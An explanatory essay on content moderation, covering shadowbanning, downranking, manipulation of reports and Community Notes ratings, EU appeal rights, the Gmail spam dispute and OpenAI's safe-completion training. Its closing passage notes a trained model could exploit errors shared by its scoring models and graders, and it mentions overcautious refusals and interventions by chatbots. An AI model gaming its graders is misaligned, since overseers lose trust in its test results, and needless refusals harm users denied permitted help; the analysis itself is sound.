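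Most users guess from far less evidence. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey of how users concluded that a platform had shadowbanned them, or secretly reduced their visibility. The most common basis was a drop in engagement (44%), followed by a check from a second account (42%). In interview studies, users have treated a gap in views between two similar posts as definitive proof, though in the example above such a gap would prove almost nothing. The platform gives them no better evidence, and *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) notes that this uncertainty can lead to accusations of bias or censorship.

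### Secrecy misleads honest senders too

Companies often keep their rules secret to stop people from gaming them. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when people have to guess a classifier's rule. They define the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error rate when people respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, a company makes more mistakes by keeping its rule secret than by revealing it.

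In the mail example, suppose the filter secretly uses the strict threshold of 40 and the honest fund guesses that it is 50. The fund spends 5 to bring its score from 55 down to 50, and the filter catches the email anyway. If the fund had known the threshold, it would have spent 15 to reach 40. Ghalme and colleagues prove that small errors in people's guesses can have large effects, because many people aim just inside where they think the threshold is and all of them fail if they are slightly wrong.

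Secrecy can also make the filter more accurate, in which case the "price of opacity" is negative. This happens if the threshold is 60 and a fraudster guesses 65, the same mistake the fund made. A company can't know whether secrecy helps or hurts its filter unless it knows what people believe about its rule. In experiments with a large set of loan applications, secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer friends' results to learn from. A small fund with no contacts in the email business is in a similar position.

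Partial disclosure is also hard to get right. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers a company that tells people only that its real rule is one of a set of possible rules. Choosing the best set is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Secrecy also hides a rule's mistakes, because the fund doesn't know enough to object. Anthropic said it hid its safeguard on AI research requests in Fable 5 partly to keep people from gaming it, but later decided that secrecy had been the wrong choice.

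A service can explain some decisions less fully than others. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) studied the messages that moderators send after removing a post. Reasoned explanations helped when the rule was clear and the person could fix the problem. For harmful or illegal content, very few features of the wording reliably improved people's later behavior. Explanations are therefore most useful for minor violations, where they also reveal the least.

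### Did a rising penalty pull creators back from the line?

Facebook once tried to use downranking to change what people create, as well as what they see. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, explained the plan in a November 2018 note, which the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) released in full. Facebook's research suggested that people engage more with a post as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. This held for nearly every category, including revealing photos and offensive speech. Creators who want attention therefore have a reason to get as close to breaking the rules as they can.

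Zuckerberg argued that a stricter line would not help, because engagement would rise toward the new line too. The solution was a ranking penalty that grows as a post approaches the line. This invented example compares it with a penalty that starts suddenly:

| How far the post has gone toward the line | Views with no penalty | Views if posts past 80% lose half | Views with a rising penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
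| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 125 | 125 | 94 |
| 50% | 150 | 150 | 75 |
| 75% | 175 | 175 | 44 |
| Just short of 100% | 200 | 100 | 0 |

The sudden penalty creates a new line at 80%, where a post gets 180 views. The rising penalty removes 25% of views from a post 25% of the way to the original line, 50% at 50% and so on, which makes the tamest post the most popular. The rising penalty must be steep to have this effect. If it grew steadily to only 60% at the original line, the most popular post would be a third of the way there.

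Downranking reduces viewing. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reports that changes the company began in January 2019 led to a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Fortune (2022) describes a six-month fault at Facebook that promoted posts the platform should have demoted, increasing their views by as much as 30%.

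It is much less clear that creators changed what they made. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2021) examined the eight months around YouTube's announcement. People on Twitter and Reddit shared fewer of the conspiracy videos that YouTube had stopped recommending, but Reddit users shared more videos from conspiracy-oriented channels in general. The channels may have moved to milder videos that escaped the penalty, or their fans may have started sharing videos themselves.

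*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) provides the best evidence on how senders adapt. It covers 412 million Facebook comments that a classifier scored for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments scoring above one threshold from the default view, without warning the sender. It deleted comments scoring above a higher threshold and warned the sender. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so a difference in what their senders did next is probably due to the action.

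Among people with no recent violation, those whose comments fell just short of deletion had an average of 0.23 later comments hidden or deleted over the next seven days. Deletion with a warning reduced that by 0.12, or about half, and the effect lasted for the 28 days of the study. Hiding a comment had no significant effect, perhaps because people can't learn from a penalty they don't notice, although hiding also applied to milder comments. Because Facebook's own systems counted the later violations, some of the reduction may come from users who learned to avoid the classifier without becoming less hostile.

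*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized trials on the neighborhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 people. Filters cut views of offensive comments by 12% in the first trial and views of offensive posts by 95% in the second. People did not visit more, post more or write fewer offensive posts in either trial. Grüning and Katsaros take this as evidence that hidden penalties don't change behavior.

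The trials can't show that for authors because they randomized viewers. Authors in the filtered group lost no more of their audience than those in the other group, so the trials tested only whether people behave better when they see less offensive content. The filter also changed very little of what people saw. In the second trial, about one in 1,700 posts people saw without the filter was offensive, while more than one in ten was hostile in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues.

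Meta has since weakened creators' incentive to avoid borderline content. In January 2025, Zuckerberg said the company's moderation had reached the point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hendrix, 2025). Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025) says the company makes borderline content less visible "for those who prefer not to see it". This is better for viewers who enjoy such content, but a creator whose followers enjoy it probably now loses little by posting it.

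### Reports and ratings as weapons

An author's rivals and supporters can also influence how a service treats a post. If the service acts on reports, people can report posts they merely disagree with. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) cites research in which people were more likely to report a statement as false if it opposed their politics, even when it was accurate. People can do this without organizing or acting in bad faith. Deliberate mass reporting is harder to study because platforms seldom publish data on reports, but users worry about it. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 respondents asked platforms to prevent malicious reports.

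People with good reasons to report often stop doing so. *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) describes several victims of abuse who said their earlier attempts had been too frustrating. A service that counts reports may therefore receive fewer from victims and more from people with a grudge.

The spammers who used hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages exploited the same weakness. A vote helps them only if it changes how the filter treats other people's mail. A mail service can remove most of the incentive by applying each vote mainly to the mailbox it came from, but the filter will then learn more slowly from honest users.

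Community Notes on X has a stronger defense, because a note needs support from raters who usually disagree. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Stanford and X, used real ratings to simulate how well the core of the system resists accounts that only pretend to disagree. Fewer than ten coordinated ratings would have been enough to publish up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores, and 27–32% of all notes below the publication threshold. A separate simulation by Laprevotte gave similar results for notes awaiting a decision. Five new accounts could get 2% of them published, ten could get 32%, and twenty 70%.

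Selvam and colleagues put the cost of manipulating one note at about $30, mostly for maintaining the accounts. Their simulation leaves out X's other defenses, and a bad note that becomes public attracts honest ratings that may remove it. X has added a check based on their work. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the new score differs too much from the original. If an attacker could count on only 1% of accounts being asked, the cost would rise to about $3,000, which would stop a prankster but perhaps not a company facing a damaging story.

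Raters can also keep good notes from being published. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that a minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. When about 12% of raters voted down every helpful note, even without coordinating, the system published no helpful notes. X removes raters who often disagree with the final result, but at that share the bad raters were determining the result. Real raters may be harder to recruit in such numbers.

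X publishes its code and ratings. This makes an attack easier to plan, but it also let outside researchers find these weaknesses. Selvam and colleagues want X to keep publishing both.

### How honest people adapt

Many people who change their behavior aren't trying to deceive anyone. TikTok creators who suspect that the platform buries posts about their identity or politics change what they post, according to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*. Some use coded words. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) finds that the more people who post toxic content disguise their language, the fewer readers understand it. Honest creators face the same trade-off. A post about suicide prevention that avoids the word "suicide" may keep its place in the feed but miss the readers who most need it, because they search for the ordinary word.

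Moderation can also lead users to post less. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how a politically neutral rule against toxic posts can silence polite people. Suppose 70% of a platform's users belong to one political side, and removing toxic posts gives every polite post 100 more readers. A writer from the majority gains 70 friendly readers and 30 who may be hostile. For a writer from the minority, the numbers are reversed, and they may decide that posting isn't worth it. The model is a possible explanation without data of its own, but the paper cites a case that fits part of it. After Reddit banned several toxic communities in 2020, some of their toxic members became more active, while most members, especially the less toxic ones, posted less or stopped.

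Both kinds of mistake can also drive people off a platform. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) cites research in which users left in frustration after platforms removed their posts without a clear explanation. An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that even after TikTok restores a post, "you still don't know what they think you did wrong". In the study of abuse victims, 28 survey respondents had quit platforms that failed to prevent the abuse they suffered there.

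Professionals can give up on an AI tool in the same way, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as accounts of the customers who wanted to rely less on Claude because of its interventions. When people leave, a classifier can look better than it is. Suppose a company flags 1,000 requests a day, of which 20 are dangerous. If the people behind half of the 980 harmless requests leave, the company flags only 510. Its false positives have halved, and the share of flags that are correct has risen from 2% to 3.9%, although the classifier hasn't changed. To distinguish this from a real improvement, the company would have to check whether people it has flagged keep using the tool as much as similar people it hasn't.

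## Which actions can people see, appeal and accept politically?

Some people who leave a service after it makes a mistake would probably have stayed if they could have had the mistake corrected. For that, they need notice that the service has acted, a reason specific enough to answer, and an appeal to someone who can reverse the decision. They may also want a review by someone the service doesn't control.

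Notifying people matters most because they can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Suppose a platform wrongly downranks 1,000 posts and tells one author in ten. If a fifth of those authors appeal and half of them win, the platform corrects ten mistakes. If it told every author, it would correct 100 with no change to its appeals process.

The table shows common practice where no law requires more.

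| Action | Notice | Reason | Appeal | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | Usually, to the author | Usually the rule, but not always the offending passage | Common on large platforms | Rare |
| Public label | Anyone who sees the post | Often part of the label | Sometimes, to the fact-checker or the platform | Rare |
| Downranking | Seldom | Seldom | Only for authors who find out | Rare |
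| Spam folder | Recipient, on opening the folder; sender no | A short warning to the recipient | The recipient can reverse it; the sender has no equivalent | None |

Chatbot users usually have no appeal either, since nobody at the company reviews a refusal.

### Europe's right to an explanation

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users rights against downranking as well as removal. Under Article 17, a service that hosts users' content must send a statement of reasons when it restricts a post for being illegal or breaking the service's terms. The article explicitly lists demotion as a restriction. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automated tools, the law or rule at issue and how to challenge the decision.

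Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision to software alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform normally pays, but the body's decision does not bind it.

Article 17 makes an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so spammers can't demand an explanation and use it to improve their next attempt. It also has a less welcome gap for posts that break no rule. If a platform demotes a link because the website loads slowly, it can call this ordinary ranking and tell the author nothing. The law requires platforms to describe the main factors in their ranking, but authors can't learn from a general description what happened to a particular post.

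Email users get less protection. Articles 20 and 21 apply to platforms that spread content to the public, not to ordinary email, so the property fund couldn't use them to challenge a spam filter.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, tested these rights after X made his account harder to find. He had posted about a proposed European law against child sexual abuse material, and X's automated system mistakenly connected the post with such material. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for him in two cases. It found in one that X had not given him the explanation Article 17 requires, and in the other that data protection law entitled him to information about the automated decision. In both his case and that of the woman who quoted abuse to complain about it, the classifier reacted to a post's subject without accounting for its purpose.

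Successful appeals are common in Europe. The European Commission reports that users have challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed. In some of the overturned cases, the user won by default because the platform supplied no evidence.

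Like complaints, these percentages are a poor guide to how often platforms are wrong. If users appeal 2,000 of 100,000 decisions and win 600, the platform has admitted mistakes in 0.6% of its decisions, but nobody has checked the other 98,000. An appeal can also be of little use to the user. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals.

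### Gmail and Republican campaign emails

The United States has no equivalent of these rights, and people there have argued for years about Gmail's spam folder. The argument began with *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), a study by computer scientists at North Carolina State University. The researchers opened 102 email accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and signed them up for messages from 236 candidates in the 2020 election. The accounts received 318,108 emails in five months.

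In accounts that nobody had interacted with, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones to spam. Outlook sent more Democratic emails to spam (95.8%) than Republican ones (75.4%). Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails.

To check whether differences between the two parties' emails explained the gap, the researchers paired messages that had similar topics or similar features, such as length, number of links and use of capital letters. Gmail's gap remained above 40 points. But the pairing did not account for a sender's reputation, such as how often earlier recipients had complained, and email filters rely heavily on reputation.

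The researchers also acted on the mail in some accounts. Reading it made little difference, but moving it did:

| Gmail accounts | Democratic emails in spam | Republican emails in spam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4 points |
| After repeatedly moving inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 points |
| After repeatedly moving spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% | 5.3 points |

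Outlook's filtering changed little when the researchers moved mail out of the spam folder. The share of emails it marked as spam fell by 5 percentage points for Democrats and 8.3 for Republicans, which widened the gap between them. Gmail users who opened their spam folder could therefore correct the filter much more effectively than Outlook users could.

Republican committees asked the Federal Election Commission to investigate Gmail's filtering, arguing that it was an illegal contribution to Democrats. Google proposed a pilot program that would let campaigns bypass the usual spam filter. Doyle reports in *Google Can Alter Spam Filter for Political Emails, FEC Decides* that the commission approved the program in August 2022. Dara Lindenbaum, a Democrat, voted for it with three Republican commissioners because it would treat both parties equally, though she said she didn't want to. More than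 2,700 public comments opposed the plan, and one supported suspending the filters.

The Republican National Committee (RNC) did not join the pilot, and in October 2022 it sued Google, alleging that Gmail had sent its fundraising emails to spam at the end of each month for ten months in a row. A Google spokesman replied that "we simply don't filter emails based on political affiliation" and that the filter reflects what users do, as Colvin and Liedtke (2022) reported in *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?* The election commission later dismissed the Republican complaint, and Google ended the pilot in early 2023.

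A federal judge at first dismissed the lawsuit because the RNC had not adequately shown that Google acted in bad faith. heise online's *FTC to Google* reports that the judge still found the unequal effect on the political parties worrying, and said Google knew about it but had not yet managed to correct it.

The RNC added new allegations, including that Google's data showed the RNC's spam rate was within Google's suggested limits. The judge dismissed the case again, this time because the RNC had not established the basic elements of its legal claims. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal on January 16, 2026. The legal scholar Eric Goldman reviews the claims in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026). The court doubted that California's rules for common carriers, businesses such as railroads that must serve everyone, fit Google's relationship with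 people who send mail to its users. It also held that the RNC could not sue under the state's civil rights law because it was not a Gmail customer and had not tried to become one. An injunction was unavailable because the RNC itself said the problem had stopped in October 2022. Goldman expected the RNC to turn to the Supreme Court, but press reports in August 2026 still described the case as dismissed.

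The civil rights ruling shows a weakness in the position of senders generally. The property fund has no account with the recipient's mail service either, so it has no complaint button to use and none of a customer's legal rights.

### A new complaint and a technical explanation

The dispute resumed in the summer of 2025, when a Republican consulting firm complained that Gmail was flagging links to WinRed, the party's main fundraising platform, while delivering similar emails from ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. On August 28, Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sent the head of Google's parent company a letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*. He warned that partisan treatment of comparable messages could be an unfair or deceptive practice and might lead to an investigation. According to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks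 Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters*, Google replied that its filters use signals such as how often people mark a sender's messages as spam, and "apply equally" whatever the sender's ideology.

Spam specialists offered another explanation to the security journalist Brian Krebs (2025). They run spamtraps, addresses that belong to nobody and so should never receive campaign mail. A sender that reaches many of them has probably bought or scraped its address list. The Estonian company Koli-Lõks found that WinRed's emails hit its traps far more often than ActBlue's. SURBL, a Dutch company whose blocklist many mail services use, saw the same pattern, and its head said the politics of a message made no difference.

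This is good evidence that WinRed's problems in 2025 had a cause other than politics. It is weaker evidence about how Gmail treated each message, because a sender that mails more people will hit more spam traps even if its lists are equally clean. It also doesn't explain why two of the three services filtered Democrats more in 2020, when the same campaigns wrote to all three. Neither Republican sending habits nor the politics of Google's staff can explain that on its own. The filters must also have weighted signals differently or learned from different users.

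WinRed disputes the technical account. Its *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down* describes Republican staff members repeatedly moving their candidates' emails to the inbox while Gmail kept filtering them. That conflicts with what Iqbal and colleagues found in 2020, though a blocklist could outweigh one user's corrections. WinRed also objected to an American mail service relying on a foreign company's list during elections.

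Google stopped using SURBL's list in September 2025. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports an estimate by the researchers Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell that Republicans lost 142,126 first-time donations in two periods of 2025 because of filtering by Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The $117 million total is about $820 per lost donation, so it presumably includes later gifts from the same people. The loss could be large whether or not the filters were right about the senders.

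### Unequal results and intent

People in this dispute conflate three claims: that Gmail filtered one party's mail more, that it did so because of the party, and that somebody at Google wanted it to. The 2020 study supports the first. Iqbal and colleagues thought political affiliation seemed to play some role, but they had "no reason to believe" that the companies had deliberately created the bias. They suggested the filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam.

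A rule that ignores politics can easily affect parties unequally. Suppose a filter sends a campaign's mail to spam if more than 0.3% of recipients complain. One party writes only to people who signed up, and 0.1% complain, while the other buys a list, and 0.5% complain. The filter will send the second party's mail to spam, including mail to supporters who asked for it.

A better test of the second claim would send identical messages under each party's name from new domains with matching histories. If the filter treated the messages differently, that would suggest it was responding to the party name or to something it had learned to associate with the name. To show intent, an investigator would still need internal documents or a rule written to hurt one side.

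But supporters who miss emails they requested lose the same thing whatever the cause. Google's latest remedy, a Verified Sender Program opened on September 8, 2026, partly addresses this. It lets registered campaigns bypass the usual filtering if they pass identity checks and users mark less than 0.3% of their mail as spam over 14 days (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). Users can still block a sender, unsubscribe or report spam, and campaigns that break the rules return to ordinary filtering, according to *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026).

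Campaigns can measure and meet a published limit. Their opponents can also exploit it, since 31 hostile subscribers could push a mailing to 10,000 people over 0.3%. The program is only for political senders, so a charity or small fund with the same problem can't use it.

### What American law protects

American law gives platforms much more freedom to rank and remove posts than European law does. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted moderation by large platforms. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority said a platform's selection and ordering of posts in a feed according to its own standards is protected expression. A state can't override those choices just to create what it considers a better balance of views.

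The majority did not decide whether this protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked whether it applies when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool decides what that means. Her question matters for language models that judge posts, although a company that writes a detailed policy for its model has a stronger claim to be expressing its own views than one that only tells it to remove "hateful" content.

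A separate statute, Section 230, shields services from many lawsuits over moderation. In the second round of the RNC's case, the trial judge decided that Section 230 did not protect Google. Goldman considers that decision a mistake, but Google won anyway.

These protections make the FTC's threat hard to carry out. Krebs reports that Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, told readers the First Amendment bars the government from policing bias in private editorial decisions. Ferguson's better argument is that a company may be deceiving its customers if it promises politically neutral filtering and secretly does something else. The FTC would have to prove that the promise was false, and unequal results alone don't prove that.

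### What people say they would accept

Surveys suggest the public partly shares the platforms' preference for mild actions. Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2023) asked 500 Americans what platforms should do about 368 news articles, many from doubtful sources. Each article received 54 ratings, split equally among liberals, conservatives and everyone else. Raters had to look for outside evidence before answering and could choose more than one action.

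| Action | Share of all ratings in favor | Articles with majority support | Liberal majority | Conservative majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 34% | 104 | 118 | 108 |
| Downrank | 27% | 70 | 80 | 74 |
| Remove | 12% | 12 | 15 | 22 |

Whenever a majority wanted an article downranked, a majority also wanted it labeled. People therefore seem to regard downranking as harsher than labeling, even though authors are less likely to notice it.

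Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in how much action they wanted overall, but each group was more willing to act against articles from the other side's sources. The two groups' ratings on removal had a correlation of 0.91 for sources with no known leaning, 0.64 for conservative sources and 0.55 for liberal ones.

Much of the disagreement was unrelated to party. On 146 of the articles, between 30% and 70% of people supported a label, and people of the same political leaning often disagreed with one another. Whatever a platform does with such an article, a large minority will think it wrong. A simple majority rule produces the fewest disagreements, so requiring a two-thirds majority would reduce the number of actions but leave more people dissatisfied in total.

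People's preferences also depend on the kind of harm. In *Bans vs. Warning Labels*, Jhaver (2024) asked 1,023 American adults how platforms should treat whole online communities that often feature certain kinds of content.

| Content | Prefer a ban | Prefer a warning | Prefer neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 45.1% | 44.1% | 10.8% |
| Violence | 39.8% | 51.1% | 9.1% |
| Sexually explicit content | 28.8% | 61.8% | 9.4% |

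People further to the right were less supportive of bans for hate speech and violence, but not for sexual content. Strong belief in free speech was associated with more support for warnings, but not significantly associated with views on bans. Evidently, many people who value free speech don't see warnings as a threat to it.

King, Phillips and Carley (2025) studied the reasons for such preferences in *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness*. They asked 1,010 American social media users about ten measures against misinformation. Perceived fairness was about twice as strongly associated with support as perceived effectiveness, and nearly ten times as strongly as perceived intrusiveness. Many respondents opposed banning repeat offenders even though they thought it would work.

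Democrats supported the measures more than Republicans and independents did, and fairness mattered somewhat more to Republicans. People also preferred platforms to adopt the measures themselves rather than under government orders. The survey can't show that making an action fairer would win it support, because people may call a measure fair when they already like it. It does suggest that a company can't win over critics merely by publishing evidence that its labels reduce sharing.

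### Labels and downranking as speech

Defenders of labels describe them as added speech, because the post stays up, the author can answer and readers decide whom to believe. They argue that a platform that had to carry a post promoting a false cancer cure, and could not comment on it, would have less freedom than its users.

Critics see a label as an official verdict. The platform places it on the author's own post, where the author can't remove it or reply on equal terms. Fact-checkers' labels have been found to work even on people who distrust fact-checkers, which strengthens this objection because a mistaken label will presumably persuade them too. When Facebook also downranks a post that it labels, it does more than add a comment. The defense that a label only adds a comment is most convincing when the label names its source, links to the evidence and carries no hidden ranking penalty.

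The best defense of downranking is that no feed can avoid it. When a feed has 35 places for thousands of posts, most won't fit, and even a chronological feed favors people who post often. If platforms had to treat all posts equally, spammers and abusers would get a share of every screen. The advocacy group TechFreedom made a similar point about email, telling the Ninth Circuit that Gmail sorts messages and does not even "carry" them.

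The case for calling downranking hidden censorship is that the author may not know it has happened. An author whose post a platform has buried can still see it on their own page and may conclude that the public read it and didn't care, whereas a writer whose letter a newspaper rejects can see that it hasn't appeared and send it elsewhere. A government could also press a platform to bury its critics' posts, and the critics would have no removed post to show a court. The Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* adds that a few companies hold this power over political messages with little accountability, even if they have no political motive. Its headline blames Gmail for losses that Ellis and Powell attributed to three mail services, but the argument about power would apply to all three.

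The two views conflict less than they seem. A platform can keep its freedom to rank and still tell authors when it has penalized a post as harmful. Anthropic did something similar when it made Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible but kept the restriction on AI research requests. A platform needn't report every routine change in ranking, because those notices would bury the important ones. The remaining disagreement is about whether the law should require platforms to disclose penalties. After *Moody*, American courts still have to decide whether a duty to explain individual decisions would burden a platform's speech too heavily.

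### Letting users choose

A platform can avoid some of these disputes by letting each user decide what to see. Since 2024, Bluesky has allowed independent services to label posts. For example, one service might label pictures of spiders, while another labels political rumors. Users subscribe to the services they trust and choose, for each kind of label, whether to hide the post, put a warning over it or show it as usual. The same post can therefore be hidden for one user and shown to another, and neither has to accept the other's judgment.

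When readers subscribe to a labeling service, its labels look more like added speech, because readers asked for them and can drop the service if it gets things wrong. Authors gain less, because an author mislabeled by a popular service has to persuade it to correct the label or lose the readers who subscribe to it, and a volunteer who runs the service may have no time for appeals. If most users choose the same service, it will have nearly as much influence as the platform's own moderators.

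Like warnings, user choice does little to protect third parties. A person looking for a target's home address will not subscribe to a service that hides it. Bluesky's official app therefore applies the company's own moderation to everyone, and users can't unsubscribe from it.

The default setting applies to everyone who never changes it, so if 5% of users change how their feed treats hostile posts, the company still decides for the other 95%. Iqbal and colleagues made the same point about email, arguing that filters should be fair from the start because undecided voters are unlikely to search their spam folders and correct mistakes.

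The default also determines what happens when people can't agree. Atreja and colleagues note that large platforms normally let a post spread until someone decides to act, so requiring broader agreement means fewer restrictions. A platform could instead limit how far every post spreads until someone approves it, and requiring broader agreement would then hold more posts back. Persuading users to accept this would be hard. Of the ten measures that King and colleagues tested, the least popular by a wide margin was a temporary delay before people could post something they had barely looked at.

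## How can a model be trained to choose among the actions?

Default settings apply to millions of items that nobody at the company will read, so a model has to pick the action for each one. Companies long trained chatbots either to answer in full or to refuse. OpenAI added a middle option, safe-completion, with GPT-5 in August 2025. A safe-completion is the most helpful answer that stays within OpenAI's safety policy, and OpenAI also uses the term for the training that produces such answers.

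*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of the old method with two requests about igniting a firework compound from a distance. Both ask for the same current, wire length and resistance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the one that begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". It had learned to judge the person's intent from the wording, although the information is equally dangerous either way.

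Safe-completion training instead evaluates the model's answer. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, reproduces GPT-5's reply to the engineering version. GPT-5 said which details it was withholding, referred the user to the manufacturer's data sheets and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

### From written policy to reward

The training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI produces examples for the model to imitate. It takes a safety-related request, adds the written policy for that type of harm and tells a reasoning model to consult the policy before answering. The model writes out its reasoning and then replies in one of three modes:

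| Mode | When the model should use it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The request is harmless | Everything they asked for |
| Safe-completion | The policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it | General guidance without operational detail |
| Refusal with redirection | Even a partial answer would be unsafe | A short reason and some alternatives |

Another model, which can see the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then deletes the policy from each request and trains the new model on the request, the reasoning and the reply. The new model learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing the text. OpenAI had used this approach, called deliberative alignment, for o1 and o3, but in those examples the model could only comply or refuse.

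The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, other models score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. One scoring model rates safety from 0 (a severe violation of the policy) to 1 (full compliance), and another rates helpfulness from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by clearly explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores.

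Here are invented scores for four replies to one dual-use question. The last column assumes that the high-level answer reveals more than it should, which lowers its safety score to 0.5.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward | Reward if the high-level answer is less safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| High-level answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | **0.54** | 0.30 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
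| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The high-level answer gets the highest reward when its safety score is above about 0.67, and the refusal with alternatives does when the score is lower. The bare refusal never gets the highest reward, although it is perfectly safe. Refusal training instead based the reward on whether the model had refused correctly.

The bare refusal also gets a lower reward than the full answer, even though the full answer is mostly unsafe. This doesn't matter when better replies are available, but it shows that the reward differs from the expected-cost rule in an earlier section. The reward can't go below zero, so an answer that helps someone build a weapon scores at most 0.05 less than a useless one.

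OpenAI changed its rules on illicit behavior as well as its training. The old policy required the model to refuse any request that came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the model should consider whether its answer would make the harmful act materially easier. It can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states a harmful aim, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

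### What OpenAI's tests found

Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those two differ in many other ways, so the first comparison is better evidence about the training method.

The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt from each model. According to OpenAI's automated graders, the safe-completion model was safer than the other model in the controlled pair on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe answers also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of that gain may come from the scale, on which a hard refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2. A model can gain a point by replacing "I can't help" with a warning, even if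 the user gets nothing they asked for.

Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behavior. They didn't see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgment.

| | Share of answers rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: safe-completion | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |
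| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. In the controlled pair, the reviewers also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers as clearly unsafe.

A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological threats. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Among GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This suggests that GPT-5 Thinking's failures are milder, but the comparison between these two models was less controlled.

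Contrary to the other results, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its counterpart on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. A model that tries to give a useful answer has more chances to reveal something harmful than one that refuses in a single sentence.

OpenAI wrote the policy, built the scoring models and ran most of the tests with its own graders. If the scoring models and graders miss the same errors, the model being trained can learn to exploit this and still pass the tests. The human reviewers are a partial check, but people without training in virology may not recognize a dangerous step in a laboratory protocol.

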